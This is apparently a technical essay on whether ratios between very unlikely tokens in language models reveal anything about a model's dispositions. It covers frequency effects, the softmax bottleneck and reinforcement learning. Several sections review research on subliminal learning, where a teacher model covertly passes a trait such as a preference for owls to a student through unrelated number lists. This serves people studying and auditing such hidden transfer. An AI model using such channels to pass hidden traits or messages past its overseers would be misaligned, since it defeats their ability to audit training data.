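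But part of the ratio may only reflect how common the two tokens are overall. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the small open model Pythia-410M that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If such neurons add c times the log-frequency to each token's logit, the log-ratio of A and B changes by c × ln(f(A)/f(B)), where f is a token's frequency. With A ten times as common as B and c = 0.3, this would contribute 0.69, about half of the 1.4, even if nothing in the context favoured A. Stolfo and colleagues also found that the less confident the model is, the closer its output is to the token frequencies in the training text. So the ratio could differ between two prompts just because the model is less certain after one than the other.

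They describe a second group, entropy neurons, which lengthen the hidden state in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. The final normalisation then scales the whole vector down, which shrinks all the logits together, much as a higher temperature would. Shrinking them by 10% reduces the log-ratio from 1.4 to 1.26 and the ratio from 4.1 to 3.5. The tokens stay in the same order, but the size of the ratio depends on the model's general confidence.

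Word frequency also has a large effect on the probability of whole sentences. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured the probabilities of grammatical sentences with more common or rarer words. In every base model, the average log-probability per word fell steadily as the words got rarer, by 2.58 on average from the most common group to the rarest. An evaluator who compares a common harmless word with a rare harmful one is therefore partly measuring word frequency.

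Weight decay, a form of regularisation used in many training programs, also affects the tail. It shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. The loss quickly restores anything useful that decay removes for common tokens, but it has so little effect on rare tokens that decay should account for more of the change. Decay shortens u(A) − u(B), the difference between the two rows, and so tends to pull the log-ratio of A and B towards zero.

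The extreme case is a token that hardly appears in the training text. In *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding*, Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) found that 87.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary accounted for only 5% of 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, an average of about 45 occurrences per vocabulary token. Some tokens are much rarer, because developers can build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the network on another. Yang and colleagues' list of rare output tokens includes "GoldMagikarp", with a probability of 7.1 × 10⁻⁹, and "RandomRedditor", with a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. Both look like pieces of usernames. The list also includes "volunte", a fragment that seldom occurs by itself because ordinary text nearly always continues it to "volunteer", which can have its own token.

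If a token never comes next in training, its row receives only the tiny downward pushes. Two such tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so the difference between their rows should mostly come from their random starting values. "GoldMagikarp" is about twice as likely as "RandomRedditor", but that ratio probably doesn't reflect any disposition of the model.

### Is most of the vocabulary noise?

Some researchers think that this is the normal condition of the tail. Hewitt and colleagues propose treating a language model as a mixture:

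model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × nearly uniform distribution.

Their reasoning starts from the loss, which goes to infinity as the probability of the observed token goes to zero. Developers often train on each text only once, so an unexpected token could turn up in new text at every step. Putting a little probability on every token protects against a huge loss. If the mixture were literally true, any two tokens that could never really come next would have a ratio close to 1.

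Hewitt and colleagues call their assumption idealised, and real tails are much more uneven than it implies. Timor and colleagues found that GPT-2's logits typically have a standard deviation between 2 and 4 within a context. Two tokens whose logits differ by one standard deviation therefore differ in probability by a factor of 7 to 55.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, keep the idea of a mixture but change the shape of the background. They claim that most logits form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) "noisy region", while a few logits far above it form an "informative region". They suggest that the noise comes from errors in the training data, regularisation, and the softmax function, which can't give an irrelevant token a probability of exactly zero. Their sampling method discards every token whose logit is more than n standard deviations below the highest one, usually with n = 1. A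 and B would be far below this cutoff.

The paper's evidence for the bell shape is a histogram of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's logits on one maths question, where the highest logit is about ten standard deviations above the mean. The rest of its evidence is the accuracy of its method. At a temperature of 3, the method answered 74.6% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while ordinary sampling answered none correctly. On the harder GPQA questions, the method scored 25.0% and ordinary sampling scored 0%, but GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would also score about 25%.

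The accuracy results show that sampling from the tail ruins answers, but they don't show that the order within the tail is random. Shuffling all the logits below the cutoff would leave the highest logit and the standard deviation unchanged, so the method would keep the same tokens and accuracy would be identical. The experiment therefore can't distinguish knowledge from noise in the discarded logits. For example, "cost" and "banana" may both be terrible ways to continue a proof, but the model may still rank one above the other because of something it learned in training.

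The bell shape is also weak evidence that the logits are random. The exam marks of 50,000 students can form a bell curve even though each mark reflects what a student knows. A logit is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and such sums often follow a rough bell curve whether or not their terms are random. The network also computes the same logits, up to rounding, whenever it processes the same text.

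It isn't clear that the logits follow a Gaussian distribution. For one random prompt, Timor and colleagues found that a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted GPT-2's logits better than a Gaussian. Narashiman and colleagues sorted the logits of ten models from highest to lowest and found that the logit at rank r is close to μ − α ln r over the top 2,000 ranks, with μ and α fitted separately in each context. The R² was about 0.99, but the formula fitted random Gaussian numbers equally well. Training does raise the slope, α, from about 0.2 in an untrained network to between 1.4 and 1.7. At a slope of 1.5, the token at rank 800 is about 4 times as probable as the token at rank 2,000, compared with 1.2 times at a slope of 0.2.

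Training clearly spreads the logits out, but this analysis doesn't consider which token has which rank, so it can't show whether the right tokens rank highest. It does show that a ratio of 4 is ordinary. If tail logits were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, about 62% of random pairs would differ by at least 1.4, the logit difference that corresponds to a ratio of 4.

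### Checking the tail against known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of a rare English sentence, so it is hard to check the probability a model gives it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* by making an artificial language. They trained one GPT-2 model on real text and treated its output as the language, so they could compute the true probability of any sequence exactly. Then they trained new models on a million sequences from this language and compared their probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others.

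The new models underestimated the probability of these unseen sequences, especially the rarest ones. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error, but the error levelled off well above zero. The missing probability had gone to malformed text. When the researchers swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in sequences up to 30 times, the more edits they made, the more the model overestimated the probability of the result.

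This matters for ratios because the two errors have opposite signs. If a well-formed sequence and a garbled one are equally rare, a model of this kind will tend to assign the garbled one a higher probability. The models were small by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues measured whole sequences, so the bias may differ in size for single tokens in a large model. An older study, *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), reports a similar problem at the token level. Low-frequency tokens contributed disproportionately to both underestimation and overestimation, and more training data eased the underestimation.

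The ordering of unlikely tokens probably improves only slowly as models get larger. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) analyses a simple model that just stores token counts. If the frequency of the r-th most common token falls as 1/r^α, the probability of generating a token that occurred exactly once among m training tokens falls roughly as m^(1/α − 1). In the paper's programming data α was about 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut this probability by about half. In a collection of stories α was 1.1, so the same increase would cut it by only about a fifth. The paper also tests real models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, comparing the uncertainty in text they generate with their loss on human text. On ordinary prose, the gap between the two was almost as large in big models as in small ones.

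Other results are more favorable to the models but provide less evidence about the tail. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated 45 public checkpoints and reduced their loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests good calibration. But rare tokens contribute so little to the loss that this result would hardly change even if their relative probabilities were badly wrong. They also point out that a model which ignores the context and always predicts overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models with the words people choose to complete a sentence. It finds that words chosen 1% of the time get about the right probability on average, but those words are still a hundred times more likely than anything in the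 tail.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-35B ranks acceptable tokens above unacceptable ones, down to rank 80,000. The researchers forced the model to use a given token at one point in a story, let it finish by always choosing the most likely next token, and had another model judge the result. Acceptable tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones. Across several model families, larger models separated the two only slightly better. The method favors odd tokens, because a capable model can often finish a sentence sensibly after a strange word. It still shows that the deep tail contains usable continuations and that rank is a poor guide to which ones they are. The order was much better on a task with few right answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, the valid tokens were all at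 the top.

### Would another training run give the same order?

Training several copies of a network from different random starts is one way to test Hinton and colleagues' worry about very negative logits. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared such models throughout training. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was lower for infrequent tokens than for frequent ones.

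Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement shrinks slowly as models get larger. In public model families, ten times as many parameters reduced it by roughly 24% to 37%.

Both groups measured disagreement with averages that weight each token by its probability. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ adds almost nothing to these averages, so two models could agree very well by this measure and still have quite different probabilities for unlikely tokens. To learn whether the order of A and B comes from the data, an evaluator would need to compare their log-ratio across several independently trained models. Public model families trained with several random seeds, such as Pythia, make this possible for small models.

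### Reinforcement learning and tokens it never samples

After pretraining, a chat model goes through post-training, which usually includes fine-tuning on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss. Two tokens that never appear in those answers therefore receive only tiny direct pushes, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them with a reward, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to one question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

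In the simplest version of this method, a policy-gradient step after sampling one token changes the logits as follows:

- sampled token: + step size × advantage × (1 − p(i))
- every other token: − step size × advantage × p(i)

If the program samples neither A nor B, the training step changes their log-ratio by −(step size) × advantage × (p(A) − p(B)), where p(A) − p(B) is 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. With a step size of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, a million such steps would move the log-ratio by less than 0.001. The two probabilities can still change a lot. If the top token already has nearly all the probability and its logit rises by 3, A and B both become about 20 times less likely.

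Reinforcement learning has almost no direct effect on a token it almost never samples, however bad the consequences of that token would be. Averaged over many samples, A's logit changes by the step size times p(A) times the average advantage of answers that continue with A. Even if all those answers were disastrous, with an advantage of −10, the average change would be about a millionth of the step size.

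Shared weights are the exception, because the same training step also moves the hidden state by Δh, which changes the log-ratio by (u(A) − u(B)) · Δh. This product has no factor of p(A) or p(B). For example, if training moves the hidden state towards the row for "Sorry", the log-ratio rises when A's row points more in that direction than B's does, even if neither token is related to apologising.

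Training can directly change the probabilities of unlikely tokens outside the tail, because the program does sample them. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were learning to solve maths problems, GRPO gradually removed unlikely uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often start a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", and accuracy collapsed even sooner. The paper's method treats tokens below 2% of the top token's probability as noise and protects the unlikely tokens above that cutoff when they occur in below-average answers. Its average accuracy on five maths tests was 60.2%, versus 57.4% for comparable GRPO, but training collapsed when the cutoff was removed.

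They justify the cutoff on the grounds that "wait" and similar words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant words at every stage of training. So the order of unlikely tokens can be informative, at least on average over many contexts. But their comparison used only the 64 most likely tokens in each context. If the top token has a probability of 90%, the cutoff is 1.8%, which is 180 times the upper limit of the tail. Their method assumes that everything in the tail is noise, and the comparison doesn't test that assumption.

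When the program occasionally samples a tail token, the token's probability is likely to be an overestimate. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) attributes this to small rounding errors in the logits used for sampling, because an upward error makes a rare token more likely to be sampled. Which tail tokens receive full-sized updates therefore depends partly on rounding errors.

### The KL-regularised optimum

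A different calculation seems to give the opposite answer. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model, the version before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For answers of one token, training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(model, reference).

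Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities still adding up to 1, gives the best possible model: p(i) is proportional to p_ref(i) × exp(r(i)/β), where r(i) is the reward for token i. For two tokens,

new log-ratio = reference log-ratio + (r(A) − r(B)) / β.

(For longer answers, r(A) becomes β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations after A.) This formula applies to rare tokens too. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0 for A and a reward of 1 for B, the log-ratio falls from 1.4 to −8.6, which means that A starts out four times as likely as B and B ends up about 5,400 times as likely as A.

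The two results are consistent because the formula describes the end point of training, and tail tokens hardly move towards it. The derivative of the penalised objective with respect to a logit is

p(i) × (r(i) − β ln(p(i)/p_ref(i)) − the average of this quantity over all tokens).

Each token's update is again scaled by p(i), so a token with a probability of 10% can get close to its optimum in a realistic amount of training, while A moves about a million times more slowly. The same factor weakens the penalty, so the penalty doesn't hold A in place either.

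This is a practical problem for anyone who uses the formula in reverse, estimating the difference in reward as β times the change in a log-ratio. That estimate may be reasonable for likely tokens. But training may never have sampled A and B, so an unchanged log-ratio between them would be compatible with any difference in reward.

### What a chat model may inherit

If post-training has so little direct effect on the tail, a chat model's tail ratios may largely be those of its base model. A harmful word that is four times as likely as a harmless one could then reflect the base model's training text rather than anything the chat model learned about how to behave. This inference from the arithmetic of training needs testing, because post-training could still have a large indirect effect on the tail through shared weights.

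The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models which split off late from a common training run disagree much less than models trained separately, and a chat model splits off from its base model only after pretraining. But Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models' output less random and raises their loss on human text. If it does this by multiplying all the logits by the same factor, it will multiply the log-ratios by that factor too. A factor of 1.3 would turn a ratio of 4 into one of about 6 without any new information about A or B.

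One could test this by running a base model and the chat model made from it on the same contexts, then plotting the chat model's log-ratios for thousands of pairs of tail tokens against the base model's. If the chat model inherits its tail, the points should lie close to a line with a slope of 1. A steeper line would mean that post-training has stretched the logits, and a wide scatter would mean that post-training has rearranged the tail by changing shared weights. The contexts should include plain text as well as conversations, because the base model may not have been trained on the markers that separate chat turns, and this could also cause scatter. If the post-training data are public, the comparison could also separate tokens that appear in those data from tokens that do not.

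## How the output layer links unrelated tokens

Training can change the ratio of A to B without using either token, because the model computes every logit from the same hidden state. That state has a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary of a recent model often has more than 100,000 tokens. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, a limit that researchers call the softmax bottleneck. Even a very unlikely token's logit carries some information about the hidden state, but it may rise because of something to do with another token.

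### The softmax bottleneck

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state and 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose someone runs it on a million contexts and records the logits in a table, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of this table is the smallest number of columns that can produce all the others by scaling and adding. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the rank can't exceed the number of hidden dimensions, however many contexts the table covers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the limit for log-probabilities is one higher, because the normaliser also varies between contexts. So the logits of 4,096 suitably chosen tokens determine the other 124,160, and therefore the log-ratio of A to B, by formulas that are the same in every context.

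The bottleneck probably matters most for unlikely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* points out that the bottleneck doesn't restrict which token can be ranked most likely, so in theory it has no effect on a model that always chooses that token. The loss also depends far more on accuracy for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. Training presumably uses the output layer's limited freedom to fit the likely tokens, and that fit then determines the logits of the unlikely ones.

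A tiny model illustrates how the output layer links unrelated tokens. Its hidden state has two numbers, x and y, and its vocabulary has four tokens.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit at (0, 3) | Logit at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (3, 1) | 3 | 9 |
| cat | (−3, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| 087 | (1, −2) | −6 | −4 |
| 512 | (−1, −2) | −6 | −8 |

A positive y favours animals over numbers. After a question about favourite animals, the hidden state is (0, 3), so "owl" and "cat" have about 50% each and each number has about 0.006%. Telling the model to love owls moves the hidden state to (2, 3). This raises the logit of "owl" from 3 to 9, but it also raises the logit of "087" from −6 to −4. The probability ratio of "087" to "512" rises from 1 to 55, though the prompt had nothing to do with numbers.

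In this model, the log-ratio of "owl" to "cat" is 6x and that of "087" to "512" is 2x, so the second is a third of the first in every context. Training could produce different rows, but with four tokens and only two dimensions, the ratio of "087" to "512" would always depend on the other ratios. It would need a third dimension to vary independently.

An evaluator who looked only at the two numbers would correctly conclude that the prompt had changed the hidden state, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had come to like the number 087. The probability of "087" actually falls from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, because the much higher logit of "owl" raises the normaliser.

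Real models have far more dimensions than this. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Suppose all rows were random and equally long, and a prompt moved the hidden state along the row for "owl" until the logit of "owl" had risen by 10. An unrelated token's logit would typically change by 0.16, and the log-ratio of two unrelated tokens by 0.22, so their ratio would change by a factor of 1.25. A log-ratio change of 0.22 is well above a noise floor of 0.04, but far too small to produce a ratio of 4.

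The largest accidental change among many tokens is bigger than a typical one. Among 1,000 number tokens, it would be a gain of about 0.5, so a search for the number most affected by owls will always find one. The bottleneck by itself therefore makes only weak links between most unrelated tokens. A strong link requires training to place two tokens' rows close together, which it does mainly for related words.

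### How much the logits reveal

If 4,096 suitable logits determine all the others, they also determine the hidden state, and mathematically this holds even if those tokens are unlikely. In practice, rounding limits this, especially for tokens that hardly occurred in training, because their rows are nearly the same. We should therefore check how much information researchers have actually recovered from logits, and from which ones.

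Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a larger table than the one above. Each row is the beginning of a text, and each column is a possible continuation paired with one token that might follow it. Each entry is that token's logit after the beginning and the continuation, minus the average logit. With about 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, the full table would be too big to store, so they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each continuation.

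The softmax bottleneck limits only the choice of the next token, so it doesn't force this larger table to have a low rank. Golowich and colleagues found that a low-rank table still approximates it. They measured this using its singular values, which give the strengths of the independent patterns in a table. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.54 for OLMo-7b. When α is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns is enough for a given relative accuracy, however large the table grows. The smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.37 before training, so the structure comes from training.

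However, an α of 0.54 is barely above the threshold. The relative error shrinks as r^(0.5 − α) for r patterns, so using a hundred times as many patterns reduces it by only about 15%. An approximation like this can capture much of a model's behaviour and still be badly wrong about a particular tail ratio.

They also repeated the analysis on OLMo-1b with the 200 most likely tokens per continuation, and again with 50 tokens chosen at random. The random sample is more relevant here because, on average, at least 45 of its 50 tokens were in the tail. OLMo's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and at most 10,000 of them can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. The results were similar, with a slightly smaller α. Singular values don't weight tokens by probability, so this is good evidence that tail logits have an orderly structure too, though it doesn't establish what the patterns mean.

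More surprisingly, Golowich and colleagues found that the relationships between the beginnings of texts largely held even when they turned the continuations into gibberish by shuffling tokens among all of them. If a weighted sum of the logits for other beginnings reproduced the logits for one beginning with ordinary continuations, the same weights usually worked with gibberish too.

They used this to generate text. For each of 50 Wikipedia snippets, they found weights that expressed the snippet as a combination of about 40,000 gibberish beginnings. At each step they ran the model only on the gibberish followed by the text generated so far, took the weighted sum of the logits, and sampled a token from the result. The 15-token continuations generally showed clear signs of the original snippet, and the token probabilities were closer to the real model's than an earlier training checkpoint's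 were. Finding the weights did require running the model on the snippet itself, followed by gibberish, and again used 50 logits per continuation. The result is still evidence against dismissing logits as meaningless just because the context is strange.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured the information more directly. They showed three models that accept images a picture of simple objects and asked whether a certain object was in it, to be answered in one word. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to work out other facts about the picture from the logits of that word. The probes used between 2 logits and 15 times the number of layers in the model, which comes to about 500 to 600. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results included these:

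| What the probe received | Object's colour | Object's size | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 35 logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| The same, with only each answer's top 20 visible | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

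The probes recovered facts that the question hadn't mentioned, though less accurately than facts it had. Accuracy fell from 85% to 48% when the probes were given only the 20 highest logits for the answer, so much of the information about colour must have been in the lower ones. When a model is choosing between "Yes" and "No", many of the tokens with those lower logits probably have probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

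But 600 logits still cover only a small part of the vocabulary, and Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in their training data. This excludes tokens that are never likely, so the experiment doesn't test the deep tail. The information was also spread over many logits; with only two, and therefore one log-ratio, the probe for colour did barely better than guessing. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, with accuracy levelling off at around 5,000. An evaluator who reads a single ratio of A to B has only one number and no labelled examples to help interpret it.

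### Owls and "087"

If tail logits reflect the hidden state, they may do so in ways unrelated to the tokens' meanings. Researchers have studied this most closely in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the lists then developed a preference for owls.

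Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that the cause is token entanglement, in which raising one token's probability also raises an unrelated token's. By their account, telling the teacher to love owls raises the probability of "owl" and of certain numbers, which then appear more often in the lists. Fine-tuning the student on the lists makes those numbers more probable, which also raises the probability of "owl".

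To find such numbers, they told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number token with the highest probability as an answer. One was "087". Then they reversed the experiment, telling the model to love the number 087 before asking about animals. "Owl", which had started with a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely tokens. For "cat" and the number 23, the probability rose from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while the original fine-tuning worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in lists written by a teacher that loved that animal.

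The change from 1% to 90% is very large, but it doesn't show that the output layer is responsible. In the reversed experiment, "087" is part of the prompt, so it passes through every layer before it affects the answer. The link could also come from ordinary text, as 747 is linked with flying. Better evidence for the output layer's role would be that the unembedding rows of "owl" and "087" are unusually close, and that separating them breaks the link.

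Zur and colleagues also tried to block the effect by discarding every token to which the teacher gave a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. But that cutoff is 500 times the upper limit of the tail. A number like "087" is in the tail as an answer to a question about animals, but it isn't especially unlikely in a list of three-digit numbers, where the average number has a probability of about 0.1%. The experiment shows that unlikely tokens contribute to subliminal learning, but not that tail tokens do.

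### A weak link in larger tests

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested 18 animals with all 1,110 number tokens in Llama-3.1's vocabulary, rather than just the most promising ones, in the 8B and 70B chat models. For each pair, he measured the log-probability of the number when the model was prompted to love the animal, and the log-probability of the animal when it was prompted to love the number. If tokens are entangled in both directions, the two should rise and fall together.

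They did, but only slightly, with an average correlation of 0.109 in the 8B model and 0.085 in the 70B model, so one direction accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Velmurugan also measured the cosine between the animals' and numbers' unembedding rows. Its correlation with the animal's log-probability was 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model. If closeness in the output layer were the main explanation, these correlations should have been much higher.

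When Velmurugan repeated the 8B run on a different type of hardware, the study's main statistic changed by only 0.0008, about a hundredth of the 0.080 drop between the two models. So rounding doesn't explain the weak correlations.

He also tested where in the network a number prompt takes effect. He ran the model on two number prompts, copied the hidden state at the answer position from one run into the other partway through the layers, and checked which prompt the final animal scores followed. Halfway through the 70B model, the scores mostly followed the copied state, with a coefficient of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the copied state fully controls the scores. In the 8B model, the coefficient at that depth was 0.04. So the first half of the larger model already produces much of the prompt's effect, which is hard to explain by the output layer alone.

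The same study shows that differences in length can produce a false sign of entanglement. Qwen3 models split a number into digits, so Velmurugan had to combine the log-probabilities of several tokens. When he averaged them per digit and included numbers of all lengths, the correlation was +0.097 for Qwen3-0.6B and +0.233 for Qwen3-1.7B. These correlations were positive because one-, two- and three-digit numbers have different average scores under both kinds of prompt. When he compared only numbers of the same length, the correlations were −0.049 and −0.032. An evaluator who compares a short harmful word with a long harmless one could make the same mistake.

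### Subliminal learning without entanglement

Even if "owl" and "087" really are linked, that link might not cause subliminal learning. According to Velmurugan's summary, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer needs neither token entanglement nor the leaking of the teacher's logits through many samples. They pointed instead to a small number of divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences choose different next tokens. Training only on those positions preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it.

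*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers a reason why so few positions matter. It took answers from a Qwen model with a preference for owls and measured how much each token's log-probability differed between prompts that expressed the preference and neutral prompts. On average, five tokens per answer accounted for 67% of the total difference, and for 71% when a model was prompted to give malicious responses.

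The teacher doesn't need to choose unlikely tokens at these positions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, which keeps every tail token out of the training data. For eagles, more random sampling worked better. The paper also found that the effect depends heavily on the prompt. In one case, a student fine-tuned on lists from a teacher that loved wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when evaluated with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The unembedding matrix is the same in both cases, so fixed links between its rows can't explain the difference on their own.

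Entanglement may still play a part in some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order, but in versions of the small model Pythia-160M they still produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's real lists. In OLMo-1B models they produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect. So the choice of numbers seems to account for much of the transfer in some small models, while in others their order matters more.

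### Distilling only the top tokens

If tail logits carried much of a teacher's preference, a student that never saw them should learn less of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo's experiments with top-K distillation come close to testing this. They fine-tuned a Pythia-160M teacher on documents describing bears as people's favourite animal. A student then wrote continuations of ordinary text that didn't mention bears, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. At each position the loss counted only the K tokens that the teacher considered most likely:

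loss = sum over the top K tokens of p_T(i) × (ln p_T(i) − ln p_S(i)),

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's.

The preference transferred at every value of K they report, and the transfer was largest when K was between 5 and 30. Using all 50,304 tokens produced less transfer. They excluded K = 1 because it damaged the students' general language ability too much. The weaker transfer with all tokens doesn't rule out a preference signal in the tail, because the loss multiplies each token's term by the teacher's probability. As in pretraining, even a tenfold error on a very unlikely token hardly changes the loss, so the student would learn almost nothing from the deep tail even if every logit in it reflected the teacher's preference for bears.

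Changing K also changes the student's target. The loss is lowest when the student gives all of its probability to the K tokens, in the same proportions as the teacher. If those tokens have 80% of the teacher's probability, the student at that minimum makes each of them 25% more likely than the teacher does. A small K therefore exaggerates any preference that shows in the teacher's top tokens, which may partly explain the peak. A fairer test of the tail would train the student to match the teacher's log-ratios between tokens with probabilities below 1 in 10,000, weighting every pair equally.

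The likely tokens contained a fairly obvious signal. The teacher put words related to bears among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the model did before fine-tuning. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed the names of ten animals from the loss (43 tokens, counting plurals and other spellings), transfer at K = 10 dropped sharply but stayed above a control student's. They couldn't rule out that other words related to bears still transmitted the preference.

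### Links between related words

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows how strong this kind of leftover signal can be. Madl fine-tuned a Pythia-410M teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", and trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every other token. No term in the loss rewarded the student for saying "seven", but the student's probability of saying it rose from about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the tail, to about 50%.

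The words whose logits rose most had unembedding rows close to that of "seven", especially "eight", "nine" and "six". When Madl removed the parts of the "seven" row that it shared with its neighbours, the probability of "seven" fell below 0.1%. Removing random directions instead had no effect. Editing the row might have weakened "seven" in other ways, so he also tried leaving the row alone and removing the neighbours from the loss. Without the nearest 100, "seven" reached only 3%, but removing 100 random tokens of similar frequency left it at 49%.

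This is much better evidence of a link through the output layer than the correlations for owls and numbers, but the linked tokens are clearly related. When Madl used number lists, as in the original subliminal learning experiments, the favoured digit reached only 1.7%, and 36 of its 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers. The links also seem to reflect something about language rather than an accident of one training run. In two separately trained versions of Pythia-410M, the sets of 40 nearest neighbours overlapped by 66% on average (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set).

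When a harmful word A has become more likely relative to B, it therefore helps to look at the words whose output-layer rows are closest to A's. If those words are also harmful and have risen with A, the change probably concerns the whole subject, which is more useful to know than a change in one word. If they are harmless words that often appear in similar sentences, A may have risen only because they did. Matched control tokens can help detect a rise that extends to unrelated words.

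## From one token to a behaviour expressed in many wordings

A model can agree to a request with "Yes", "Sure" or "Here are the steps", and it can refuse in at least as many ways. An evaluator who compares the probability of "Yes" with that of "No" is using each word to represent a whole behaviour. The other wordings can easily have more total probability than these two, so the ratio can favour "No" even when the model is more likely to agree.

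### Writing out the sum

A behaviour is a set of complete answers, and its probability is the sum of theirs. With x for the prompt,

P(behaviour | x) = sum of P(s | x) over every answer s that shows the behaviour.

The model can usually spell the same answer with several different sequences of tokens, so each P(s | x) is a sum too:

P(s | x) = sum of p(v₁ | x) × p(v₂ | x, v₁) × … over every token sequence v that spells s.

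A reasoning model adds a third sum, because it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes this one as

P(s | x) = sum of p(z | x) × P(s | x, z) over every chain of thought z.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens, so nobody can add them up one by one. But we can group them by their first token:

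P(behaviour | x) = sum of p(t | x) × P(behaviour | x, t) over every token t.

The last factor is the share of answers beginning with t that show the behaviour. One pass through the network gives p(t | x) for every token, but not these shares.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it will help with something dubious, and these are the only first tokens:

| First token | Probability | Share that agree | Agreeing answers | Refusing answers |
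|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 65% | 4% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| Sorry | 15% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Sure | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Yes | 8% | 90% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| No | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 80% |

The model's first token is four times as likely to be "Yes" as "No", even though the model refuses four times as often as it agrees. Most refusals start with "I", as in "I can't help with that", so comparing "Yes" with "No" misses them. Some answers that start with "Yes" go on to refuse, and some that start with "No" agree, as in "No problem".

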